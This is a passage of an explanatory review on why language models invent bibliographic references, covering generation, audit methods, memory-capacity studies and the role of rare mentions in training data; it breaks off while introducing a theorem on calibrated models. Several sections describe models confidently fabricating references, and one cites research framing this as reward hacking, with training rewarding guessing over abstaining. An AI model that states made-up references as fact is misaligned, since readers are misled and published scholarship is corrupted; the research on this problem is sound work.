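# Model size, memorized knowledge and why language models still invent references

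## How a language model writes a reference from memory

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them for references, which give the authors, title, venue, year and identifier that let a reader find a published work. Some of the references they produce match no existing work, and some of those reach print. In *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) reported that the journal *Nature* screened some 4,000 publications from 2025 and checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65 of them, at least one reference pointed to a work that did not seem to exist. If 65 in 4,000 is typical of the year's seven million or so scholarly publications, a rough estimate is that more than 110,000 contain such a reference.

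Many chatbots can search the web before they answer. Without a search tool, a model has only its parameters, which are the numbers, usually billions, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its parameters alone. Whatever the parameters hold about a paper shows only in the probabilities the model gives to the next piece of text. They contain no list of publications that a program could consult.

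### One piece of text at a time

Those pieces are tokens: words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of many small steps, as Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, set out in logarithmic form:

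P(t₁ t₂ … tₘ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

Each t is a token, and the upright bar means "given".

Suppose a user asks for a paper on swifts that nest in cities. The request is part of the text, so it raises the probability of surnames that appeared near swifts and cities in the training data. If the model picks "Hollis", that name becomes part of the text too and raises the probability of people who have published with Hollis. The model then predicts the title from the topic and authors, the venue from all three, and the year from when such authors wrote for such a venue. The DOI, the permanent code that publishers register for a work, comes last. The model can predict its opening digits from the publisher, but has almost no basis for predicting the rest unless it has memorized them.

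No step in this sequence checks that the work exists. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a combination of tokens that tend to occur together, such as a field's familiar surnames and its best-known conference.

The model writes a correct reference through the same steps. If the training text contained the Hollis paper many times, then after the authors' names the model assigns nearly all the probability to the first word of the true title, then to the second, and so on to the end of the record. If the paper was rare or absent, the probability spreads over many plausible words, and the software still has to pick one. Both outputs look like references because the model learned the form from far more examples than it saw of any single paper.

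Repeating a question can help distinguish real references from invented ones. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked models in separate sessions who had written a given work. The models gave consistent answers for real works but often named different authors for invented ones. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated whole requests. On their measure of stability, valid references averaged up to 0.58 and invented ones no more than 0.23. Agrawal and colleagues say the signal is useful but only partly reliable.

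A single reference can also mix recalled and invented details. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked models without web search to supply a missing reference for biomedical passages. Among the references that named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, 97.1% had the right journal and 95.8% the right year, but only 51.7% had the right author list. When the list was wrong, the first author was typically correct and the coauthors were invented. A likely reason is that many texts cite a paper by its first author, as in "Hollis et al.", and few name the later authors.

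*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a case in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash got a paper's title, authors, year and venue right but its page numbers wrong. The model gave pages 539–547 instead of 548–556, a range of the correct length in the wrong position. In tests reported in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026), a model replaced the author name "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" with the more common "Manal Abu Hammad". Both models had web search switched on.

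Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that writing one word at a time is not itself the cause of invented references, because any probability distribution over whole texts can be expressed as a chain of next-word probabilities, and human speakers also produce one word at a time. A model with the right probabilities would write correct references this way. An explanation of invented references therefore has to show how training leaves the probabilities wrong, or leaves them spread over many possible answers while the model still gives one.

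### What training contributes

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which has only learned to predict text from a very large collection of it. Post-training then trains it to follow instructions and give answers that evaluators prefer. A base model often gives no references, which partly explains any low count of invented ones. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) found a citation in 5.3% of answers from the base version of OLMo-2, an openly released model with 13 billion parameters, and in 76.3% of answers from its final post-trained version.

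An exposure is one occurrence of a fact in the training text. Citations are only one source of exposures to a paper. Kalai and Vempala point out that even a paper nobody cites often appears on its authors' CVs, on institutional web pages and in several indexes. Still, a few famous papers occur thousands of times, while the very many works in the long tail get only a few mentions each.

A model that cannot recall a work can abstain instead of guessing, either by declining to give a reference or by answering that none is known, but this is uncommon. Of the 26 models that Topaz and colleagues tested, 24 declined in fewer than 3% of responses, and most of those 24 never declined.

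### Four kinds of faulty reference

The usual phrase, "hallucinated citation", covers faults that need different remedies. Every name, title and journal in the table below is made up. Suppose that these two works exist: Hollis and Dvorak (2014), "Nest-site fidelity in urban swifts", *Journal of City Ornithology*; and Okafor and Brandt (2017), "Traffic noise and fledging in kestrels", *Urban Wildlife Letters*.

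| Fault | Made-up example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | Lind and Castell (2016), "Roof colour and breeding density in swifts", *Avian Cities Review* | No such work exists |
| Hybrid reference | Okafor and Brandt (2014), "Nest-site fidelity in urban swifts", *Journal of City Ornithology* | A real title carries another paper's authors |
| Metadata error | Hollis and Dvorak (2015), "Nest-site fidelity in urban swifts", *Journal of City Ornithology* | The work exists; the year is off by one |
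| Real work that does not support the claim | Hollis and Dvorak (2014), cited correctly for the sentence "Traffic noise reduces the number of swift chicks" | The paper did not study noise |

A hybrid reference is fabricated, since it identifies no existing work, but each part of it can look correct in a quick search. Naddaf and Quill analyze one from a study of chatbot output. Its first author publishes on the subject, the coauthors have written with her before, and the title reuses words from their papers. The volume matches the year. The DOI leads nowhere, but it begins like the journal's real ones.

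The failure in the last row is different because the reference itself is correct, so only someone who reads the paper will notice the problem. Most audits of fabrication, including the one by Topaz and colleagues, do not test for it.

### Why published rates disagree

The fabrication rate is the share of a model's references that are fabricated. Two large audits reported very different rates for the same two models. Xu and colleagues found 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 45.8% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, while *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) reports 28.9% and 33.5%. The gap between the models is more than 30 percentage points in the first audit and less than five in the second. The audits covered different subjects (computer science in one, four mixed fields in the other), used different prompts and had different rules for what to count.

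Researchers would classify the made-up hybrid above differently, since it combines a real title, venue and year with another work's authors. Naboulsi explicitly treats a wrong year or venue as a metadata error, but a real title with a different work's authors as a fabrication. Xu and colleagues compare only titles, so they would pass the hybrid as valid. Topaz and colleagues also start from the title, and would record a real paper with a wrong author list. Naser gives 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and accepts a reference at 80, so the hybrid would score exactly enough to be accepted.

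A check can also count a real paper as invented. In a survey of earlier work, Rao and Callison-Burch describe a 2024 medical study that called a reference hallucinated if two of three fields (title, first author, year) were wrong. Under that rule, a reference to a real paper counts as hallucinated if it misspells the first author and gets the year wrong. Failing to find a work doesn't quite prove that it was invented, either. Naser had a search-equipped model re-examine 75 references that his matching had classed as hallucinated, and eight were real.

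Naboulsi counts fabrication per answer, and marks an answer as fabricated if even one of its citations is invented or is a real work that does not support the claim. This gives higher figures than counting per reference. If one reference in five is fabricated, independently of the others, an answer with five references has a 67% chance of containing at least one fabricated reference. An answer with no references is not marked as fabricated.

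Online search further complicates the comparison, because Xu and colleagues enabled it for half their requests and pooled both halves into one rate per model. Models with search can also still rely on memory. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three models that invoked search for 97.4% of entries, and accuracy per field still fell from 92.7% for popular papers to 65.0% for recent ones. Often the model had found the right paper but reconstructed its details from memory instead of copying them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that search-equipped systems fabricated 3–13% of the web addresses in their citations, a rate that applies to links rather than works.

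A model can lower its fabrication rate by declining to give references more often. In the audit by Topaz and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of responses, but it declined 52.1% of the time. Among the responses in which it did give a reference, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same company, fabricated in 13.0% of responses and hardly ever declined, so a smaller share of the references it gave were fabricated. A reader who wants to avoid false references may well prefer the model that declines, but its lower overall rate is not evidence that it has memorized more references.

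Counting per reference does not entirely solve this problem. In Naser's data, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate, 11.4% of 3,555 references. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 8,471 references in response to the same prompts, and 6,023 of them matched real works, compared with 3,149 for GPT-5-mini. The smaller list may reflect better knowledge or just an earlier stop. Stopping early can help because the best-remembered works tend to come first. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine models write references from memory and found that accuracy was highest for the first two in a list. For Mistral-Small, which has 24 billion parameters, the share of correct titles fell from 52.7% to 34.1% when the request grew from five references to fifteen. Xu and colleagues varied the request between 10 and 30 references and found no consistent effect, possibly because most of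 the decline happens by the tenth reference.

### Explanations and open disputes

Researchers offer three explanations for why models invent references. The first is that a model can store only a limited number of bits of fact per parameter, so a model of a given size cannot hold every bibliographic record. The second is that a model doesn't learn a record well enough to recall it if the record occurs only a few times in the training text, even when the model has room for it. The third is that training and evaluation give credit for an answer and none for abstaining, so a model scores better by guessing than by admitting it doesn't know.

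These can all be true at once, and the argument is mostly about how much each contributes. The answer depends on three questions. First, does greater size itself reduce fabrication, given that training data and post-training were also changing while measured rates fell? Second, do the largest models still fabricate references because they lack capacity, because they saw the real ones too rarely in training, or because they learned a habit of answering? Third, are their fabrications harder to detect than the cruder ones of small models, and if so, is that because they are more plausible?

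## The view that fabrication is a limit of storage

On the storage view, models invent references because most bibliographic records did not fit in their parameters. Nobody can work out a reference by reasoning. An expert on city birds could guess that somebody has studied where swifts nest, but not that Hollis and Dvorak (the made-up authors from earlier) did so in 2014. A model that hasn't stored a record can only guess, so a larger model, which has room for more records, should guess less often.

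Whether limited storage could fully explain fabricated references depends partly on how many bits a parameter can hold, how many bits a reference takes up, and how many references there are. Most of the research concerns bits per parameter.

### Counting stored facts with invented people

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one of 1,024 equally likely options takes ten bits. It is hard to measure how many bits a model has stored from ordinary web text, because nobody knows how many separate facts the text contains. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used made-up facts to avoid this problem.

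Each fact is a tuple of name, attribute and value, such as (Anya Forger, birthday, 10/2/1996). A program invented up to 20 million people and gave each a gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. It then turned the tuples into short English biographies. Since the program drew every value at random from a list of known length, the amount of information in a biography is known exactly. There are about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations of values, so one person's attributes carry about 47.6 bits, or log₂(2.1 × 10¹⁴).

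Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on nothing but these biographies and then looked at the probability each model gave to the correct names and values. With the losses expressed in bits, their measure for a model with P parameters and N people is:

bits per parameter = N × [(log₂ N₀ − L_name) + (log₂ S₀ − L_value)] / P

N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of values. L_value is the average number of bits, out of 47.6, that the model still lacks about a person's values once it has the name. The remaining bits count as stored knowledge. L_name is the equivalent for names, but even a perfect model cannot predict whose biography comes next, so each name counts for at most log₂(N₀/N) bits, where N is the number of people. With ten million people, that is 4 bits. Stock phrases such as "was born on" do not count. A model that had learned all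 ten million biographies would therefore hold about 516 million bits.

GPT-2-style models with between one million and half a billion parameters peaked at about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when training showed them each fact 1,000 times, and none exceeded 2.3. The models learned almost all of the data if it needed no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. Depth and width made little difference, and the newer LLaMA and Mistral designs did about as well. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

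Stored bits are useful only if the model can produce them on request. Allen-Zhu and Li found that their models could do this after some further training on questions and answers, but only if each person's facts had appeared in many different wordings. In their earlier work, models trained on only one fixed wording could recite it but could answer almost no questions about it. The capacity figure is therefore an upper limit on what a model can recall, and a model may recall much less about a reference that always appears in the same few strings.

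### What lowers the two-bit figure

When models saw each fact 100 times in training instead of 1,000, their capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. A rarer fact therefore takes more parameters to store, if the model learns it at all.

Developers often round a model's parameters after training so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Rounding from 16 bits to 8 barely reduced the amount of knowledge a model could store, but rounding to 4 bits cut this capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

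Many of the largest current models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into blocks called experts and runs only a few of them for each token. The idle experts still store facts, so a model with 32 experts had a capacity only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model of the same total size, even though it used just 8.8% of its parameters at a time.

Junk data reduced capacity by far the most. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts text that held nothing worth learning. At 100 exposures, capacity for the useful facts fell twentyfold, to about 0.05 bits per parameter. More repetition recovered most of the loss. At 1,000 exposures, capacity was 1.3 times lower than with 100 exposures and no junk. Adding a label, similar to a website's domain name, to the start of every useful passage reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold. Without being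 told to, the model learned to prioritize storing labeled text. Real training text mixes bibliographies with much other material, so the figure of 2 bits per parameter is probably too high for references.

### Why another method gives 3.6 bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) define memorization as the number of bits saved when a model is used to compress a text. The better the model predicts the text, the fewer bits are needed to encode it. On ordinary text, some of the saving comes from knowing English in general. To exclude that, they trained models on random sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704, and general knowledge doesn't help predict any of them. If a sequence can be encoded in 300 bits using a trained model, the model has memorized the other 404.

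Morris and colleagues added more sequences until the total amount a model stored stopped rising. For models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, it leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training at 32-bit precision instead of 16-bit raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra digits stored nothing. On the largest dataset, eight million sequences, one model had stored little more than half its usual total when training stopped. They expected further training to close the gap.

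Morris and colleagues call their estimate of 3.6 bits slightly larger than the 2 bits of Allen-Zhu and Li, but the two methods measure different things. Morris and colleagues use random sequences, which have no meaning and no name attached. The model only has to continue each sequence from its beginning, and any improvement in its predictions counts toward the estimate. Allen-Zhu and Li use biographies, where the model has to connect a name with values across many differently worded sentences, and their estimate leaves out what the parameters store about the wording. Writing a reference is closer to the biography task, since a user supplies a topic or an author and the model has to recall the rest. The higher estimate therefore doesn't show that a model can hold 80% more references.

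The measured number of bits stored per parameter varies with the experimental set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapts the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and reports about 0.8 bits per parameter. In all three studies, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and the storage view depends more on that than on the exact figure.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text. Once the text exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorized less about individual passages and relied more on patterns that many passages share. They suggest that a model without the capacity to store items separately has to share information between them. If the same happens with bibliographies, a model short of capacity would lose the individual records but keep each field's familiar surnames, venues and title styles, roughly as invented references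 do.

### Facts from the real world

Real facts are connected to one another, unlike the values in invented biographies. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) used a commercial table of ten million companies, with fields such as founding date, legal representative and longitude. They defined capacity as the largest number of facts a model could reproduce exactly in at least 95% of cases.

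Capacity again rose linearly with model size, and a line fitted to the small models correctly predicted the result for one about eight times larger. The researchers then applied the same method to Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts. They estimated that a model would need about a trillion parameters, or 67 per fact, and 100 passes through the data to memorize all of it. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest model had half a billion parameters. A typical training run also passes over its text only about once, and with fewer than 35 passes their models could hardly memorize anything accurately, although a common fact can occur many times in a single pass.

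They trained models to name a company's legal representative and, for the same companies, to name the company from the representative. Learning the second task used as much capacity as learning facts about different companies would have, so a model apparently stores the two directions separately. If the same is true of bibliographic records, a model that can give a paper's authors from its title may still be unable to give the title from the authors, and learning both would take twice the capacity.

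Lu and colleagues also tested models on companies that were not in their training data. The models sometimes guessed facts correctly from clues in the companies' names. A region in the name, for example, narrows down the longitude enough for a guess to work. A paper's topic also gives clues about who wrote it, but a guess that is only nearly right still names the wrong people.

### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

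If obscure facts take up parameters, the number of them a model has stored should indicate its size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, built a test on this idea, with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Typical questions ask when a university was founded or a bridge opened. Li excluded questions whose answers could be worked out by rule. Li tried the questions on six models of increasing size, from one with half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and assigned each question to a tier according to the smallest model that got it right. The seventh tier holds the questions that none of the six answered correctly. A later check removed 89 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers.

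Li then tested 93 open-weight models from 19 developers, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The sizes of these models are known because their developers publish the parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number active for each token (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that idle experts store facts too.

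Li also asked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the estimated gain in score at a fixed size was 0.13 percentage points a month, which was not distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33). But on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, models of a fixed size gained about 2 points a month.

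Li's result may be the best evidence for the storage view. Morris and colleagues note that developers train models on ever more text while parameter counts stay in the billions. If models missed obscure facts only because they had seen too little text about them, the extra text should have helped. The result is not conclusive, because the added text may mention those facts no more often. Li also scores a refusal as a wrong answer, so if newer models refuse more often, their scores would hide a real gain.

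The questions closest to testing bibliographic memory asked models to name the subfield of each of 345 computer scientists, along with one paper, system, institution or coauthor. On average, models recognized 7% of researchers with fewer than 100 citations and 59% of those with at least 10,000. Citation measures explained only about 35% of the variation. Models recognized researchers known for widely used software more often than their citations would suggest, and those with common East Asian names less often. The task is easier than writing a reference, since a correct subfield and one correct coauthor or employer are enough.

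There are good reasons to be cautious about the test as a whole. It comes from a preprint by a single author, Li, at the company Pine AI. Li says that an AI coding agent ran the experiments and did the writing under Li's direction. Outside readers found that an earlier version did not score answers as it described, and Li revised the method in response. The sorting procedure also dropped about 15% of candidate questions because a smaller model had answered correctly where a larger one failed, which builds some of the link between size and score into the test. Larger models also usually train on more text, so the link cannot show the effect of storage alone.

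The size estimates for closed models are very rough. The 90% prediction interval extends about threefold in each direction, so the range for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. Refusals distort the estimates further. Claude Opus 4.5 is estimated at 892 billion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li attributes the lower estimate to more frequent refusals, not to a smaller model.

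### Would every reference fit?

Suppose, for illustration, that a reference takes 200 bits: 100 for a ten-word title, 60 for three authors, and 40 for the venue, year, volume and pages. Suppose also that there are 250 million works to store.

250,000,000 × 200 bits = 5 × 10¹⁰ bits

Storing the records at 2 bits per parameter requires 25 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model could store at most 28% of them, and only if it stored nothing else, including English. A trillion-parameter model could store them all in 2.5% of its capacity.

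The answer changes a good deal with the storage rate:

| Storage rate taken from | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 14 billion |
| 1,000 exposures (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 25 billion |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 50 billion |
| 1,000 exposures, then rounding to 4 bits | 0.7 | 71 billion |
| 100 exposures, with seven parts junk to one part useful text | 0.05 | 1 trillion |

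If a model has to store each record three times, to be found by topic, by title and by author, every figure in the last column triples.

Under most of these assumptions, the largest models have ample room, so capacity cannot by itself explain why they still invent references. Some of Li's results also suggest that models fail to recall facts they have stored. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, answered 16.5% of the sixth-tier questions directly and 46.4% when it wrote out its reasoning first. This gain was unusually large. Across 30 such comparisons, reasoning raised the overall score by an average of 2.3 points, though it lowered some models' scores.

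### Competition for the same parameters

Defenders of the storage view can reply that references compete for a model's capacity with grammar, programming, arithmetic and every other kind of fact. In small-scale experiments by Lu and colleagues, a model memorized fewer company facts when it was also trained on a language-reasoning task or a sentiment task. New facts can also displace old ones. A model that had memorized 20.9% of a set of longitudes retained none of them after further training on book authors.

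Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, argue that references compete poorly for a model's limited storage. Training reduces the average prediction error over all the text, so it favors whatever helps most often. Memorizing a 200-bit reference that occurs five times saves at most 1,000 bits of error in one pass through the text. Learning a regularity of English that saves a hundredth of a bit on each of a trillion tokens saves ten billion bits, as much as memorizing ten million such references.

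They also measured how far storage can fall below nominal capacity. When they fine-tuned an existing model by training a small set of added parameters, it stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per added parameter, compared with about 2 in small models they trained from scratch. This kind of fine-tuning restricts what the added parameters can do, so the figures don't apply to pretraining.

This reply keeps the storage view tenable, but makes it depend on the share of the model's capacity that training devotes to bibliographic records, rather than on the model's size. For the trillion-parameter model above, at 2 bits per parameter, that share would have to be below 2.5%. This is plausible, but none of these studies measures it. The share also depends on how often each record occurs, so we cannot use the storage view to predict which references will be missing unless we combine it with the view that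 rare mentions are to blame.

### Why a shortage of memory leads to invention

Limited storage explains why a model hasn't memorized a reference, but not why it confidently gives a false one instead of leaving a gap. Guo and Li offer a mathematical reason. They consider a model that is given a plausible claim and must assign a probability, from 0 to 1, that the claim is on a list of true facts. The facts are random, and false claims vastly outnumber them. The model has been trained on every fact, so ignorance of unseen facts plays no part.

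Their theorem gives the least memory that a given level of accuracy requires:

bits per fact = KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N)

Here μ_K is the distribution of the model's confidence over true claims, μ_N is its distribution over false ones, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are. Telling true from false more sharply takes more memory. Guo and Li then worked out which distributions make the best use of limited memory when the penalty is the usual logarithmic one. In the optimal solution, every true claim gets the same high confidence. Most false claims get zero, but a fraction q gets exactly the same high confidence as the true ones. The memory needed is log₂(1/q) bits per fact, so with b bits per fact:

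q = 2⁻ᵇ

On this view, a model is like a library that keeps a short code for each book instead of the full record. Every real book matches a stored code, but a few imaginary ones also match by chance. Allowing twice as many false matches saves one bit per book, so it makes sense to accept some when space is short. With 10 bits per fact, about one false claim in 1,024 passes. If there were a million plausible false references for every real one, about a thousand of them would pass with 10 bits per fact, and about one would pass with 20.

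At this optimum, a confidence threshold strict enough to reject the false claims the model accepts would also reject all the true ones. A model can make fewer false claims by rejecting more true ones, but it cannot eliminate false claims unless it rejects everything or has unlimited memory.

Guo and Li tested the prediction on very small models that had to recognize 15,145 random strings of letters. As predicted, some false strings received the same high confidence as true ones, and in the model they examined most closely, the results came within about 12% of the theoretical limit. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, to recognize 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, among false ones with realistic publisher prefixes. Memory use was 14–22% above the theoretical minimum, and the model did no better with ISBNs than with random numbers. Starting from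 a pretrained model made training much faster than starting from scratch but did not noticeably reduce the memory needed.

These experiments trained the models on labeled false claims and asked them to judge a claim, whereas a chatbot has to write one. Real chatbots also seem to be some way from the optimum. Agrawal and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both found that when a question is repeated, answers about invented references vary more than answers about real ones, which should not happen if both received exactly the same confidence. The theorem shows that a shortage of memory can produce confident inventions even with perfect training data, but current models evidently retain some information about which of their references are real.

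## The view that fabrication follows from how rarely a work is mentioned

A trillion-parameter model probably has room for every bibliographic record, yet models of about that size still invent references. On the exposure view, they do this where the training text mentioned the real works too rarely. Each mention of a fact shifts the parameters slightly, so a model learns a paper well if it appears in thousands of documents but retains almost nothing about one that appears in five. On this view, a larger model learns more from each mention, but the number of mentions determines which references it lacks.

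The main argument for this view is that recall varies widely within a single model. The same chatbot can cite one paper correctly, including its page numbers, and then invent the next reference. Its size is the same in both cases, so size cannot explain the difference.

### Counting the documents behind a fact

Much of the evidence goes back to *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022). The researchers took two standard sets of factual questions and estimated how many training documents were relevant to each one. They searched 2.1 terabytes of text with software that recognizes named people, places and things. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. These counts are rough, because when the researchers read a sample of 300 of the counted documents, only 33% contained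 the answer and another 27% contained something relevant.

They then tested BLOOM, a family of open models whose training text is public. The largest version, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when the training text contained ten relevant documents and more than 55% when it contained 10,000. Size also had a large effect, even when relevant documents were plentiful. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest version was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters.

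The relevant count is the number of documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For questions where fewer than five documents mentioned both, the number that mentioned only one of them no longer predicted accuracy. If references work the same way, a famous author's name does not help a model recall her obscure paper, because the model must have been trained on documents that contain the name and the title together.

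Kandpal and colleagues found that people who had the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and that models given the right Wikipedia passage showed the same pattern. This suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder.

A correlation could have some other cause, so the researchers also changed the training text. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages, deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, and trained a second model on what remained. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It barely changed on questions that had few, because the first model had not learned those facts either. The deletions removed about 30% of the collection, so the second model also had less training overall, which may account for part of the drop. The experiment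 is still good evidence that exposure causes recall, though it used one model size and short factual answers instead of references.

Adding more text of the same kind may not help much. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training collections and found that facts rare in one were usually rare in the others (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97). This could explain why newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size on Li's test of obscure knowledge, even though developers had been adding training text.

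### How much a larger model would help

For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose by a nearly constant amount with each tenfold increase in parameters (R² = 0.98 for a log-linear fit). Kandpal and colleagues extended this trend and estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, over five million times as many as its largest version has.

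The estimate of 10¹⁸ parameters is fragile because the line is so shallow that small changes in its slope change the result greatly. If accuracy rose a third faster from the 176-billion-parameter model onward, the estimate would fall to about 2 × 10¹⁶. In their introduction, Kandpal and colleagues give a quadrillion parameters (10¹⁵) as an example of the size needed, which is a thousandth of the first estimate.

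Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, were more pessimistic about rare facts. They wrote 14,000 questions about people, places and works, and measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one from the same family with 20 billion scored 16%, and a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Nearly all the improvement from size was on popular subjects. They concluded that larger models can reliably learn facts about less popular subjects, but that no practical size would extend this far into the long tail.

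### Why each tenfold increase brings the same gain

A simple model of recall can produce both results. Suppose that a language model with P parameters recalls a work if the training text mentions it at least m times, and that m falls as a power of P:

m = C / Pᵃ

C and a are constants. In logarithms, this becomes:

log₁₀ m = log₁₀ C − a × log₁₀ P

Multiplying P by ten adds 1 to log₁₀ P, so it lowers log₁₀ m by a, whatever the model's size. If works are sorted into tiers, with a tenth as many mentions per work in each tier as in the one before, each tenfold increase in model size extends coverage by a number of tiers equal to a. If a is 0.5, a model must be 100 times larger to cover one more tier. On a test with equally many questions from every tier, the score rises by the same number of points with each tenfold increase in size.

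The numbers in the following table are assumed. A model with a billion parameters needs 1,000 mentions of a work to recall it, and a is 0.5. The field has 100,000 works. The best-known has 100,000 mentions, the second has half as many as the first, the third has a third as many as the first, and so on down to a single mention for the last.

| Parameters | Mentions needed | Works recalled | Share of the field's works | Share of all mentions that go to recalled works |
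|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 43% |
| 10 billion | 316 | 316 | 0.3% | 52% |
| 100 billion | 100 | 1,000 | 1% | 62% |
| 1 trillion | 32 | 3,162 | 3% | 71% |
| 10 trillion | 10 | 10,000 | 10% | 81% |
| 1 quadrillion | 1 | 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

The last column rises by about 9.5 points for each tenfold increase in size (the final row is a hundredfold increase). If people ask about works roughly as often as the training text mentions them, the trillion-parameter model can answer 71% of their requests, so its coverage will seem broad even though it cannot recall 97% of the works in the field.

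Accuracy in the BLOOM tests climbed gradually with the number of documents, so there is no sharp threshold in practice. Such a straight line is also not evidence that exposure, rather than storage, is the limit. Suppose storage were the only limit and a model filled a fixed share of its capacity with records, starting with the most-mentioned works. A model ten times larger would hold ten times as many records, and in the assumed field the least-mentioned of them would have a tenth as many mentions. This gives the same formula with a = 1. To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to vary the number of mentions while the model has capacity to spare.

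### What later models changed

Li found the same straight line across many developers' models, whereas Kandpal and colleagues had studied a few model families. Li's results also suggest why Mallen and colleagues saw so little improvement on rare facts. Each tenfold increase in model size added 28 percentage points in the third of Li's seven tiers of obscurity, 30 in the fourth and about 2 in the seventh. Increasing size helps most with facts slightly more obscure than those a model already gets right, and the models of 2022 were probably too small to learn the rarest facts. However, Li sorted the questions by which models could answer them, so the even spacing of the tiers is partly a result of the sorting and does not confirm the formula above.

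Models can now recall more of the long tail of rarely mentioned facts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 67% of the questions in the sixth tier, which contains questions that Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, had failed to answer correctly. Li's questions differ from those used in 2022, so this result cannot correct the estimate of 10¹⁸ parameters, but it does suggest that Mallen and colleagues were too pessimistic about what models of practical size could achieve. However, the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes failures on rarely mentioned facts as persistent.

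Li's data also suggest that a model's recall depends on how often its training text states the particular fact, not on how famous the subject is. For subjects with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding or opening year only 47% of the time. For the most obscure subjects, the rates were much closer, at 30% and 26%. Text about a famous bridge repeats its name far more often than the year it opened. Similarly, a paper's volume and page numbers rarely appear outside full references.

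### Facts that occur exactly once

Kalai and Vempala proved a theorem about the extreme case, in which a fact appears only once in the training text. The theorem applies to arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts or from rules, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday.

The theorem applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala extend the idea to the statements a model writes. A model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability have, on average, that same frequency in real text. Pretraining pushes a base model toward calibration because it rewards accurate probabilities.

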